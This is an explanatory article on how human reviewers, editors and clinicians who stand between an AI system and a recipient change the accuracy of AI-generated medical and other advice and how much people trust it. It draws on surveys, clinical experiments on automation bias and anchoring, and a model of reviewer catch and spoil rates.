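# How human intermediaries change trust and safety in AI-generated advice

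## How people come between an AI system and the person it advises

People sometimes get advice directly from an AI system, as when someone types a question into a chatbot and reads the answer. Often the advice comes through an intermediary, a person who reviews, edits, selects or passes on AI-generated advice before the recipient gets it. An intermediary might be a doctor who approves a reply drafted by a language model, a banker who signs off an automated recommendation, or an editor who picks the best of several texts. The recipient then decides whether to act on the advice. In direct deployment, an AI system advises recipients without a person checking each answer.

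An intermediary may make AI-generated advice safer, but this needs evidence, because an intermediary can catch a mistake but can also make it more credible by attaching a professional's name to it. Most of the research on how often each happens comes from medicine, with some from finance, law and consulting.

### One question by two routes

Suppose a patient who is tired all the time messages her clinic through its patient portal to ask which supplements would help. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, drafts a reply, which appears with her message in the doctor's inbox. The doctor can then edit the draft or write a reply from scratch, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

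Suppose the draft recommends iron, vitamin B12 and vitamin D. The doctor reads it and sees in the record that the patient complained last spring of heavy snoring. He or she adds a line asking the patient to come in for a blood test and a talk about her sleep, then sends the message. The patient receives it as a message from her doctor, and she may book the appointment, buy the supplements or do neither.

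Clinics adopted these tools because their doctors were short of time. Portal messages rose 157% above pre-pandemic levels, and answering them now often runs past the end of the working day. The design is therefore awkward from the start, because the check depends on the doctor's attention, which the tool is meant to save.

Suppose the patient instead puts the same question to a public chatbot. In this example from Naheed Ali, a Miami physician interviewed in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026), Ali expects the chatbot to list iron, B12 and vitamin D, perhaps without suggesting that she consider thyroid problems, anaemia, sleep apnoea or depression. This is a doctor's guess, not a test result, and a good current model might well raise all four. But if the answer does leave something out, nobody is there to catch it before it reaches her. Nobody has looked at her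 record, and nobody will ask in six weeks whether she is still tired. She does get an answer within seconds, at any hour, and many people find that trade-off worthwhile. PBS News (2026) reported that Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Texas who takes weight-loss injections, asks ChatGPT about symptoms instead of calling her doctor.

### Four roles and six jobs

The doctor in the example must approve each answer before it goes out. People usually mean this arrangement when they speak of a "human in the loop", but an intermediary can come in at other points.

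An intermediary may instead run the system several times and pass on the output that seems best, or a blend of several.

A professional may also consult an AI system privately and then advise in their own words, so the recipient may not know that AI was involved. One in four general practitioners (family doctors) in the UK now use generative AI in clinical practice, according to Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025), and 95% report no formal training in it. Research Live's *Seventh of the public using AI for health advice* gives a much lower figure of 8%, but for use in clinical decisions, which is presumably narrower than use in clinical practice. The British public's average guess for that 8% figure was 39%. In the US, nearly half of adults were unsure whether AI had already played a part in their own care, according to a Pew Research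 Center survey reported by Healthcare Dive, a trade news site.

Finally, the system may answer recipients itself, with a person stepping in only when the software flags a case or the recipient asks for help. This arrangement depends on the software or the recipient recognising when a person is needed. The supplement list above contains nothing that would alarm anyone, so neither the software nor the patient has an obvious reason to call a doctor. Users of public chatbots often consult a professional on their own, but many do not. In a March 2026 poll by KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, 58% of those who had used AI for physical-health advice said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who had used it for mental-health advice.

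What the intermediary does in any of these roles is a separate matter, and at least six jobs are worth keeping apart.

The most familiar job is checking facts, such as whether the iron dose is right and whether iron interferes with anything the patient already takes. Supplying context is a different job, because a draft can be wrong for this patient even if every statement in it is true. The snoring in the record was context. How much context a model lacks depends on what the clinic or the user gives it. One of the clinical pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed put the doctor's latest assessment and plan into the model's instructions, which made some of the replies useful. KFF found that 41% of people who use AI for health have uploaded personal medical information such as test results. People may therefore need to supply less context as systems gain access to records, at least for facts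 that somebody has written down.

An intermediary selects which advice to pass on, if any, explains it in terms the recipient can use, and answers follow-up questions. An intermediary who sees the recipient again can also notice when the advice fails, as when a doctor learns at a later visit that an iron supplement didn't help. Editors and consultants who pass on a text and never meet the reader again can't check this way.

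The last job is to be answerable for the advice, so that someone can demand an explanation or damages if it does harm. The law on this is unsettled. Tanatarova describes a draft bill in Utah that would establish who can be held legally responsible when AI errors harm patients. The candidates include AI developers, doctors and healthcare organisations.

In practice, a person can easily do some of these jobs without doing the others. A doctor who approves forty drafts in ten minutes is accountable for all of them but has checked the facts in few. A sister who is a nurse may supply better context than anyone else without being accountable for the advice. A recipient who sees only the doctor's name at the end of the message learns that someone is accountable but has to guess about the other five jobs.

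### What selection hides

Choosing among an AI system's outputs itself affects what readers see. On 8 September 2020 the Guardian ran an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The robot was GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. According to Tobitt (2020), in *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece*, the model was run by Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley. He gave it a brief that included some opening lines and generated eight articles because GPT-3's quality varied. Amana Fontanella-Khan, the opinion editor of Guardian US, then combined the "most thought-provoking" parts into one article.

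An editor's note under the article disclosed this. Critics thought the note came too late. The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) complained that the small print undermined the headline. Charlie Beckett, who led a project on journalism and AI at the London School of Economics, said he would have liked to see the raw material. Fontanella-Khan replied that editors treat human writers the same way, and that the piece represented what GPT-3 could produce at its best.

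That reply is fair but incomplete, because readers took the article as evidence of what the system could do, and the best of eight outputs is very poor evidence of what it usually does. Suppose each output independently has a one in two chance of being good. The chance that all eight are bad is (1/2)^8, or 1 in 256, so the chance that at least one is good is 255 in 256, or about 99.6%. An editor who can recognize a good output will almost always have one to print. Someone who reads only what the editor prints sees a system that almost never fails, but if they ask the system a question directly, they will get a bad answer half the time.

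In general, if a share p of outputs is good and the editor has n of them, the chance of at least one good output is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With eight outputs, the chance that the editor has at least one good one is 57% if the system is right one time in ten, 83% if it is right one time in five, 99.6% if it is right half the time, and 99.999999% if it is right nine times in ten. The last two look the same to the reader, who can therefore learn almost nothing from the selected text about whether the system is right half the time or nearly always.

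The calculation overstates the benefit of selection in two ways. First, it assumes that outputs fail independently, but eight answers from one model may well share a mistake. If all eight are right or wrong together, selection adds nothing and the figure falls back to 50%. Second, it assumes that the selector can tell good outputs from bad. If a selector passes 80% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, then sends on any one that passed, the recipient gets a good output 80% of the time, given that half were good to begin with. Running the system eighty times instead of eight doesn't change that percentage, because it is limited by the selector's judgement.

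This matters more for advice than for opinion columns, because an editor can judge whether a paragraph is thought-provoking by reading it, while checking a dose requires information that isn't in the text. If fluency and accuracy are unrelated, someone who picks the most fluent of eight medical answers may make the advice much more persuasive but no more accurate.

Clinicians who approve AI drafts one at a time are also selecting what patients see. In one pilot in live clinics that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used a fifth of the drafts on average, and patients never saw the rest. If a patient there learns that AI helped write her doctor's excellent reply and concludes that a chatbot would do as well, she makes the same mistake as the Guardian reader, because she is judging the AI only by drafts that a clinician chose to use.

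### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust, in this setting, is how likely a recipient thinks the advice is to be right. Reliance is how often recipients act on the advice, as distinct from how much they say they trust it. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the actual accuracy of the advice. It can miss in either direction:

- Too high: a chatbot's dosage advice is right 70 times in 100, a patient believes it is right 95 times, and she takes wrong doses that she would otherwise have questioned.
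- Too low: the advice is right 95 times in 100, a patient believes it is right 50 times, and he ignores warnings that would have helped him.

A recipient can trust a system the right amount on average and still trust some of its answers too much. If a system correctly answers 95% of questions about common conditions and 50% of questions about rare ones, and two-thirds of all questions are about common conditions, its overall accuracy is 80%. A recipient who gives every answer 80% trust matches that average but trusts the answers about rare conditions far too much.

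An intermediary can move trust and accuracy by different amounts. The means is endorsement, the signal, by name, label or signature, that a person stands behind the advice. If a doctor's review lifts accuracy from 80% to 85%, and the doctor's name lifts the patient's trust from 60% to 95%, then the advice has improved and the patient has gone from trusting it too little to trusting it too much. (The figures are invented.)

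Surveys mostly measure stated trust, and the answers depend heavily on how the pollster asks. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which 33% of recent users of AI for health said they trusted the information, 34% distrusted it and the rest chose a neutral answer. KFF counted "a fair amount" of trust as trust, and found it in 69% of people who had used AI for physical-health advice and 18% of those who had not. Because the two polls measured trust differently, their results don't show that trust among users doubled in the months between them.

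In the Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said that AI information had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days. Only 4% of users said they strongly trusted its accuracy, so at least ten in every fourteen who skipped a visit had less than strong trust in the information. This does not prove that people act on advice they distrust, since everyone who skipped a visit could belong to the third of users who trust it.

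### How many people take advice from AI directly

About half of US adults (49%) now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In that February survey, 20% said they used them for medical advice and 10% for emotional support or advice. Sixty percent of adults, no doubt including many chatbot users, read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so a lot of AI advice reaches people who did not ask for it.

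The figure for health is higher when the question is more specific. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, listed eight health-related reasons for using a chatbot and found in June that 34% of US adults had used one for at least one of them. A quarter used chatbots to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF's March poll put use over the past year at 32%. Regular use is growing fast. In May, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

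Much of this use supplements a doctor, but some of it replaces one. King's Health Partners (2026) found that 15% of the UK public have used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service. About one in five of KFF's health users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for turning to AI, and about as many said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten US health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. Since 63% of the day falls outside those hours, or 73% of the week if clinics close at weekends, people seem to be asking at all hours and not especially at night. For most of the time outside clinic hours, though, an ordinary clinic has no doctor at work to approve a draft.

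Kemp reports in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* that 18% of US adults who sought financial guidance in the past year got some from AI tools, or roughly one in seven of all US adults. Of those who sought guidance, 32% got some from professional advisers. The gap in confidence is much wider. Among all US adults, 79% have at least some confidence in financial advisers' expertise, while no more than three in ten have at least some confidence in AI's.

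## Three views of what the human adds

Medical associations and many regulators say that human review makes AI-generated advice safer. Critics say that review mostly makes the advice look safer, an argument that goes back to studies of power stations and aircraft. More recently, some doctors and investors have argued that AI systems should often advise people directly, because reviewers are scarce and may make good answers worse.

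### Review protects the recipient

The simplest argument for human review is that people and models make different mistakes. Researchers at Dartmouth College compared AI-drafted replies with doctors' own, using 146,000 conversations between 10,000 patients and their primary care doctors. In one example from *Writing patient messages with AI*, in Today's Hospitalist, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, while a doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. Timothy Burdick, a physician on the team, expects better models to make this work much faster, but he doesn't foresee a time when a reply goes out "without a clinician editing it first".

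A doctor who checks a model's answers could in principle catch nine in ten of its mistakes, even if the doctor errs twice as often as the model. Suppose the model gets 5% of questions wrong, a doctor working alone would get 10% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 questions, the model gets 50 wrong, and the doctor working alone would get 45 of those right. But a doctor who reads the model's draft first is subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it independently. This makes the doctor's mistakes more like the model's, so the doctor catches fewer than 45.

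The professional may also know things about the case that the model doesn't, such as the snoring in the tired patient's record. Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, take this further in an article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises. They accept that AI increasingly matches or beats doctors at diagnosis. They still think that a doctor has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment and own the result, and that no gain in accuracy would change this. Suppose a model correctly works out that one drug gives a patient slightly better odds of surviving five years and that another has milder side effects. Somebody has to decide which matters more to her. (An advocate of direct advice would answer that she can decide this herself.)

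Medical bodies put most weight on having someone accountable for the result. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) requires a "physician-in-the-loop", meaning that a licensed physician must review AI outputs and keep final authority over them before they affect anyone's care. The association accepts that AI may do some well-defined tasks by itself if a human remains accountable. It also says that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must always lie with the physician, which is in tension with its call for developers, healthcare organisations and physicians to share legal liability in proportion to their roles.

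Regulators reason in much the same way. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it called human oversight, along with other safeguards, "strictly necessary" to reduce AI's risks to safety and fundamental rights. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses an algorithm in a high-impact case. Both examples come from *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021). The paper opposes such rules but fairly describes their appeal, which is that the government gets an algorithm's accuracy and consistency while keeping a person's discretion for unusual cases.

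Some engineers have tried to build the kind of review that these bodies ask for. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text but must not give them a diagnosis or suggest a treatment. A second AI agent checks each reply and removes any advice specific to the patient. When the interview ends, g-AMIE writes up the case with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care doctor then reads the write-up beside the full transcript, edits it where necessary, and either authorises the message or follows up with the patient directly. The doctor can do this after the patient has left the chat.

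The precedent is ordinary medical supervision, in which senior doctors answer for the work of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The comparison is sensible but loose, since Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that supervision has no standard protocol and varies from place to place. Supervisors also learn over months where each clinician they oversee is weak. A doctor can learn a model's weaknesses too, but may have to start again whenever the vendor updates it.

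Supporters of review disagree about how long it will be needed. The American Medical Association (AMA) and the American College of Physicians both want AI to stay in a "supportive role", according to Advisory Board (2026). The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop." Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA* that by October the association had a framework for AI agents under which AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, which implies that AI could earn it. Burdick does not expect this to happen, and Parsons and Rodman's case for review does not depend on accuracy.

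The difference matters because improvements in AI will weaken some of these arguments more than others. Better models make fewer mistakes for a doctor to catch, and models with access to records are missing less context, but neither change makes anyone answerable for the advice. But a hospital or a software company could pay damages for answers that no person had checked, so accountability is a better reason to have a responsible party than to have someone check the answers.

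### Review lends authority

The critics' oldest argument is about attention and skill. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants, with some examples from aircraft, where computers handled normal running and a human operator stood by. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they think operators unreliable. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate.
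2. One of those tasks is taking over when something goes wrong. This needs more skill than normal running, but skill fades without practice. The first operators of an automated plant could live off what they had learned by running it manually, and later ones would have nothing to live off.
3. Another task is watching for faults. Experiments had found that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour.
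4. The computer is there because it does the job better than the operator. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it's hard to see how it could be good enough to check them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

Not all of this applies to a doctor reviewing drafts in an inbox. Each draft is a new text, unlike a dial that doesn't move, and the doctor can usually take a minute to look something up. But harmful drafts may be rare and may look much like harmless ones. A doctor who reads forty drafts a day will see, on average, two harmful ones a day if 5% are harmful, but only one every two and a half days if 1% are. Doctors can also lose skills, and supporters of review accept this. The World Medical Association wants simulation exercises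 and periodic practice so that doctors can still override an AI system or work without it. Bainbridge proposed much the same for plant operators.

Her claim that a weaker judge can't check a stronger one is overstated. The doctor in the arithmetic above erred twice as often as the model but still knew the answer to most of the questions the model got wrong, though it is hard to know which questions those are.

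Bainbridge's argument explains why a reviewer might catch few errors. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examines who is blamed for the errors the reviewer misses. A moral crumple zone is a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

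Elish's starting point is that as automation spreads, control moves to the machine and its designers, while formal responsibility stays with the operator. For example, US aviation rules have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the crew, as its designers intended. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor more than they fly. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down, and the plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news outlets focused on the pilots' confusion. One CNN story didn't mention until its second half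 that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Certification rules also shifted blame toward the pilots. Under those rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so this one hadn't failed and only the crew was left to blame.

Elish says the same thing happened after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time, were off while the software was driving. Early on, the local police chief thought that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges.

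Blame doesn't always fall this way. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public.

A doctor who signs AI-drafted messages falls somewhere between these cases. A bad reply usually causes harm slowly and without news coverage, which leaves time to find out what went wrong. But unlike the Therac-25 technicians, the doctor had the faulty text on the screen and approved it, and so is the obvious person to blame. If everyone blames the doctor, patients and managers may trust the drafting tool as much as before.

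Green makes a related argument about government. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms, such as those that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen require human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Most of the research he reviewed suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. If so, he argues, the policies do harm by allowing agencies to adopt algorithms that nobody would accept without human oversight.

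Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in a risk score called COMPAS, but allowed judges to use it at sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the lower court would have given the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, which is the effect that worried the court.

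Oversight also shifts blame to people lower in the hierarchy. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that facial recognition hadn't failed, although the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would keep human oversight, but before an agency adopts an algorithm, he wants it to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then to win public approval. His evidence fits predictions that nobody can look up, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, better than advice that the human can check, such as a dose that a pharmacist can look up. He also cites one evaluation in which child-welfare staff overrode many of their tool's errors, so oversight doesn't always fail, even in government.

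### Advice should often go direct

In August 2026, four authors made the case in the medical journal *JAMA* against the human reviewer. They were Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist who once advised the White House on health policy; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow; Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist; and Neal Khosla, who runs the health-AI company Curai Health.

They first argue that generative AI "rivals or outperforms" doctors at gathering information from patients, making diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They also argue that models will keep improving, while doctors who rely on them may lose skill. Bainbridge feared the same loss, but her remedy was to give the human more practice.

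Most importantly for intermediaries, the authors argue that once AI alone is reliably better than doctors alone at a task, adding a doctor tends to make the results worse. Medical Economics reports that they cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. They conclude that autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030", which is a narrower claim than saying doctors are obsolete.

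The earlier example of the doctor and the model shows how review could do this. Out of 1,000 questions, the doctor would be right and the model wrong on 45, and the reverse would be true on 95. A doctor who overrules the model at every disagreement therefore fixes 45 answers and spoils 95, and accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. A doctor who never overrules it changes nothing. Review helps only if the doctor can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart well enough to fix more answers than he or she spoils.

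Some specialists in medical computing now have a similar worry. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a comment in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, cites complex reasoning tasks on which AI alone can beat people who have access to the same AI. This goes against the field's old assumption that a person and a computer do better together. The tasks don't cover all of clinical practice, as the comment notes, and neither do medical licensing exams.

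The rest of the case is about the supply of doctors. If a doctor takes two minutes to review an answer, a thousand answers take more than 33 hours, or most of a working week. Review can even take longer than writing. Burdick, who wants a clinician to edit every reply, warns that a doctor who has to change three-quarters of a draft might have done better to start from scratch. And if a doctor must approve every answer, people who can't afford a doctor or can't get an appointment may get no advice at all.

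The replies to the *JAMA* article most relevant to intermediaries concern the limits of those five tasks. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, agrees that AI will eventually learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate statement of the problem, but he thinks the article neglects what else physicians bring and the likelihood that patients will keep valuing it. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, urges caution because of medicine's long experience with quality improvement, which measures the process of care separately from its outcomes. All five tasks are processes, so a model can do them well without improving the outcome, for example when it chooses the right test but the patient doesn't turn up for it.

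Both camps have interests at stake. The AMA represents doctors, and one of the *JAMA* authors runs a company that stands to gain if AI can practise without them. Southwick (2026), who interviewed Emanuel in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, lists regulatory clearance, malpractice and payment among the unsettled practical questions. The US Food and Drug Administration has begun to address regulatory clearance. In the same week as the *JAMA* article, according to Owens, it released a discussion paper that considered assessing generative AI devices in a similar way to physicians.

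### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to a few quantities. Suppose an AI system gives N answers, and let

- e be the share of its answers that are harmful;
- c be the catch rate, the share of harmful AI answers that the intermediary corrects or withholds;
- s be the spoil rate, the share of good AI answers that the intermediary makes harmful;
- r0 be reliance on unreviewed advice, meaning how often recipients act on it;
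- r1 be reliance on reviewed advice.

The number of harmful answers that recipients follow is then

N·e·r0 without review, and

N·r1·[e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s] with review.

The first term in the square brackets represents the harmful answers the reviewer misses, and the second represents the good answers the reviewer spoils. The formula assumes that recipients follow harmful answers as often as good ones.

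The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any study. An AI system gives 1,000 answers, of which 5% are harmful. The reviewer catches 35% of the harmful answers and doesn't spoil any good ones. Recipients follow 60% of unreviewed answers and 75% of reviewed ones. Without review, they follow 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 30 harmful answers. With review, they follow 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.65 × 0.75 ≈ 24.4. The reviewer stops 35% of the harmful answers, but the number that people follow falls by only 19%, because they are more likely to follow reviewed answers.

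If the reviewer also spoils 1% of the 950 good answers, that creates 9.5 new harmful answers, and the number of harmful answers that recipients follow rises to 31.5. Review then does slightly more harm than no review, even though the reviewer catches more than a third of the AI system's harmful answers.

If s is zero, review reduces the number of harmful answers followed whenever the catch rate is above

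1 − r0/r1

which is 20% here. Neither N nor e appears in this expression, so a reviewer who spoils nothing faces the same threshold whether the AI system is good or bad. If reviewers do spoil some answers, the threshold becomes

1 − r0/r1 + s(1 − e)/e

and the quality of the AI system matters a great deal. With the same reliance figures, the catch rate that a reviewer needs is:

| Share of AI answers that are harmful | Spoils none | Spoils 0.1% | Spoils 1% |
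|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 20.9% | 29% |
| 5% | 20% | 21.9% | 39% |
| 1% | 20% | 29.9% | 119% |

When only 1% of answers are harmful, the reviewer has 99 good answers to spoil for every harmful one to catch. A reviewer who spoils about 1.2% of the good answers would have to catch 119% of the harmful ones to break even, which is impossible. This calculation illustrates the *JAMA* paper's argument. It assumes that the spoil rate stays the same as the AI system improves, but the rate might fall, since doctors may edit less when the drafts are better.

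Supporters of review expect c to be high and s to be close to zero. Bainbridge's argument is a reason to expect a low c. Applied to advice, Green's complaint about a false sense of security is that r1 rises by more than c can justify. Advocates of direct advice expect e to keep falling until s matters more than c. Researchers can measure all of these. The formula leaves out who takes the blame, which is Elish's subject, and who owns the outcome, which is central to Parsons and Rodman's case.

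Counting only harmful answers also makes review look worse than it is, because higher reliance spreads good advice as well. In the example with a 1% spoil rate, recipients follow 570 good answers without review and at least 705 with it. Review leads people to follow about 135 more good answers and 1.5 more harmful ones, a ratio of 90 to one. That could still do far more harm than good if the good answers are about vitamins and the harmful ones are about lethal drug doses, but it does far more good than harm if the good answers persuade people to have a lump examined and the harmful ones waste an afternoon.

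The comparison also holds N fixed, although reviewers can rarely check answers as fast as a machine produces them. If a clinic's doctors have time to review only 200 of the 1,000 answers and the clinic sends no unreviewed ones, patients will follow far fewer harmful answers, but mainly because 800 patients get no reply.

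## Do reviewers catch errors in AI advice?

Reviewers catch some of an AI system's errors and miss many. In a 2026 experiment with dermatology questions, physicians ended up with the right answer in only about a third of the cases where the AI system's answer was wrong. To catch an error, a reviewer has to know the right answer or work it out, and then prefer it to the AI system's answer. The physicians in that experiment didn't know the right answer about half the time. When they did, they gave it up in about one case in three.

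### Knowing the right answer and keeping it

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment with CORA, a system they built that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook before answering a question, then shows the passages it used. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the physicians first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer and passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their original choice.

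The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. Since a rise in the average can hide a good deal of misplaced trust, Chanda and colleagues also calculated two measures of reliance, each covering one kind of disagreement:

- Relative AI reliance covers decisions where the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. It is the share in which the physician switched to CORA's answer, which was 110 of 171, or 64.3%.
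- Relative self-reliance covers decisions where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. It is the share in which the physician kept the right answer, which was 31 of 48, or 64.6%.

A physician who always accepted CORA's answer would score 100% for relative AI reliance and 0% for relative self-reliance. One who always ignored it would score the reverse, and a perfect judge would score 100% on both. The physicians fell well short of perfect, but they didn't simply defer to CORA.

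Neither measure is the catch rate. Relative self-reliance comes closer, but it leaves out every case in which the physician was wrong from the start. The study's counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 44 of these the physician's first answer was wrong too, and not one of the 44 ended up right. In the other 48, physicians kept their right answer 31 times. So the catch rate was

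(share of CORA's errors where the physician started out right) × (share of those where the physician didn't give way)

= 48/92 × 31/48 ≈ 0.52 × 0.65 ≈ 34%

which happens to be close to the 35% in the earlier invented example.

Physicians working alone were right on 71% of all decisions but on only 52% of those where CORA was wrong. The earlier arithmetic, in which a doctor could in principle catch nine in ten of a model's mistakes, assumed that the two make unrelated mistakes. Here the mistakes overlapped, presumably because a hard question is often hard for people and models alike. This limits what vigilance can achieve. If no physician had ever given way to CORA, they would still have caught only 52% of its errors. (The researchers had asked them not to consult books or colleagues, and a doctor at work can do both.)

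Physicians were much more likely to accept CORA's answer, right or wrong, when they judged that a cited passage supported it. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) if they thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer, and in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they thought none did. When CORA was right, they switched to its answer 76.9% of the time if a passage seemed to support it and 34% of the time if none did.

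It was reasonable for physicians to go by the citations, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting passage and on 65.8% of the others. But a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without establishing the answer, and physicians couldn't reliably tell when that was the case.

The gap between 34.8% and 92% is probably too large to be chance, but it is based on 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't control which answers came with convincing passages. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already leaning toward that answer may have rated its sources generously, partly for that reason. Bad advice also doesn't explain all 23 of the right answers that physicians gave up. CORA was wrong in 17 of those cases, so it must have given the same right answer as the physician in the other six, which look like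 second thoughts or slips.

### Why reviewers accept a wrong answer

One reason is anchoring, people's tendency to keep their judgements close to the first figure or text they see. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured it in pathology. In the study, 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then estimated again two weeks later with an AI system's figure on the screen. In the statistical model that best described their final estimates, their own earlier figure had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figure 0.44. With those weights, someone who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at roughly 29%.

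Moving about halfway towards independent advice is often sensible, but the participants moved towards the AI's figure even when it was poor, although they moved less. A shift of a few percentage points can matter, because one common type of genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, a participant crossed from the correct side of that line to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI figure, and in 29, a participant crossed from the wrong side to the correct side after seeing a correct one.

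Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%. That is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and there was no error to miss, so it doesn't mean that reviewers miss 7% of errors. Calculated the same way, the rate in the CORA experiment is 17 out of 736, or 2%, even though those physicians gave up a right answer in 35% of the cases where they had one and then received wrong advice. The pathology experiment also had no second round without AI, so some of the 38 cases may just be people giving a different estimate on a different day.

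Written drafts seem to anchor people as well. In an experiment by Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, six cancer doctors answered questions from 100 invented patients and later edited drafts that GPT-4 had written for the same questions. The edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to what the doctors had written unaided. The researchers hadn't told the doctors who wrote the drafts, and in 31% of cases the doctors thought a person had, so part of the effect may come from starting with any draft at all. In both the CORA and pathology experiments, participants recorded their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a doctor who opens a message with a draft attached may never form one.

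Good prose makes errors harder for reviewers to catch. The paper *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that when a recommendation is fluent and coherent, doctors put less effort into thinking of alternatives and are more likely to accept it uncritically. This is plausible, though the CORA results on citations are better evidence for the general point than for the effect of fluency. When a colleague gives a bad answer in a hurry, the haste often shows, whereas a language model's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones.

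Reviewers can also miss omissions, because there is no incorrect statement to notice. In the Mass General Brigham experiment, the most dangerous drafts were mostly ones that failed to tell a patient to get help urgently. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), the Dartmouth study described earlier, found a similar but milder weakness. About 36% of clinicians' replies asked the patient about symptoms, compared with only 2% of drafts by small open models without special instructions. More detailed instructions raised that to 26%. A doctor checking a draft for mistakes may find every sentence correct and still not think of a missing question, such as whether the patient could be pregnant.

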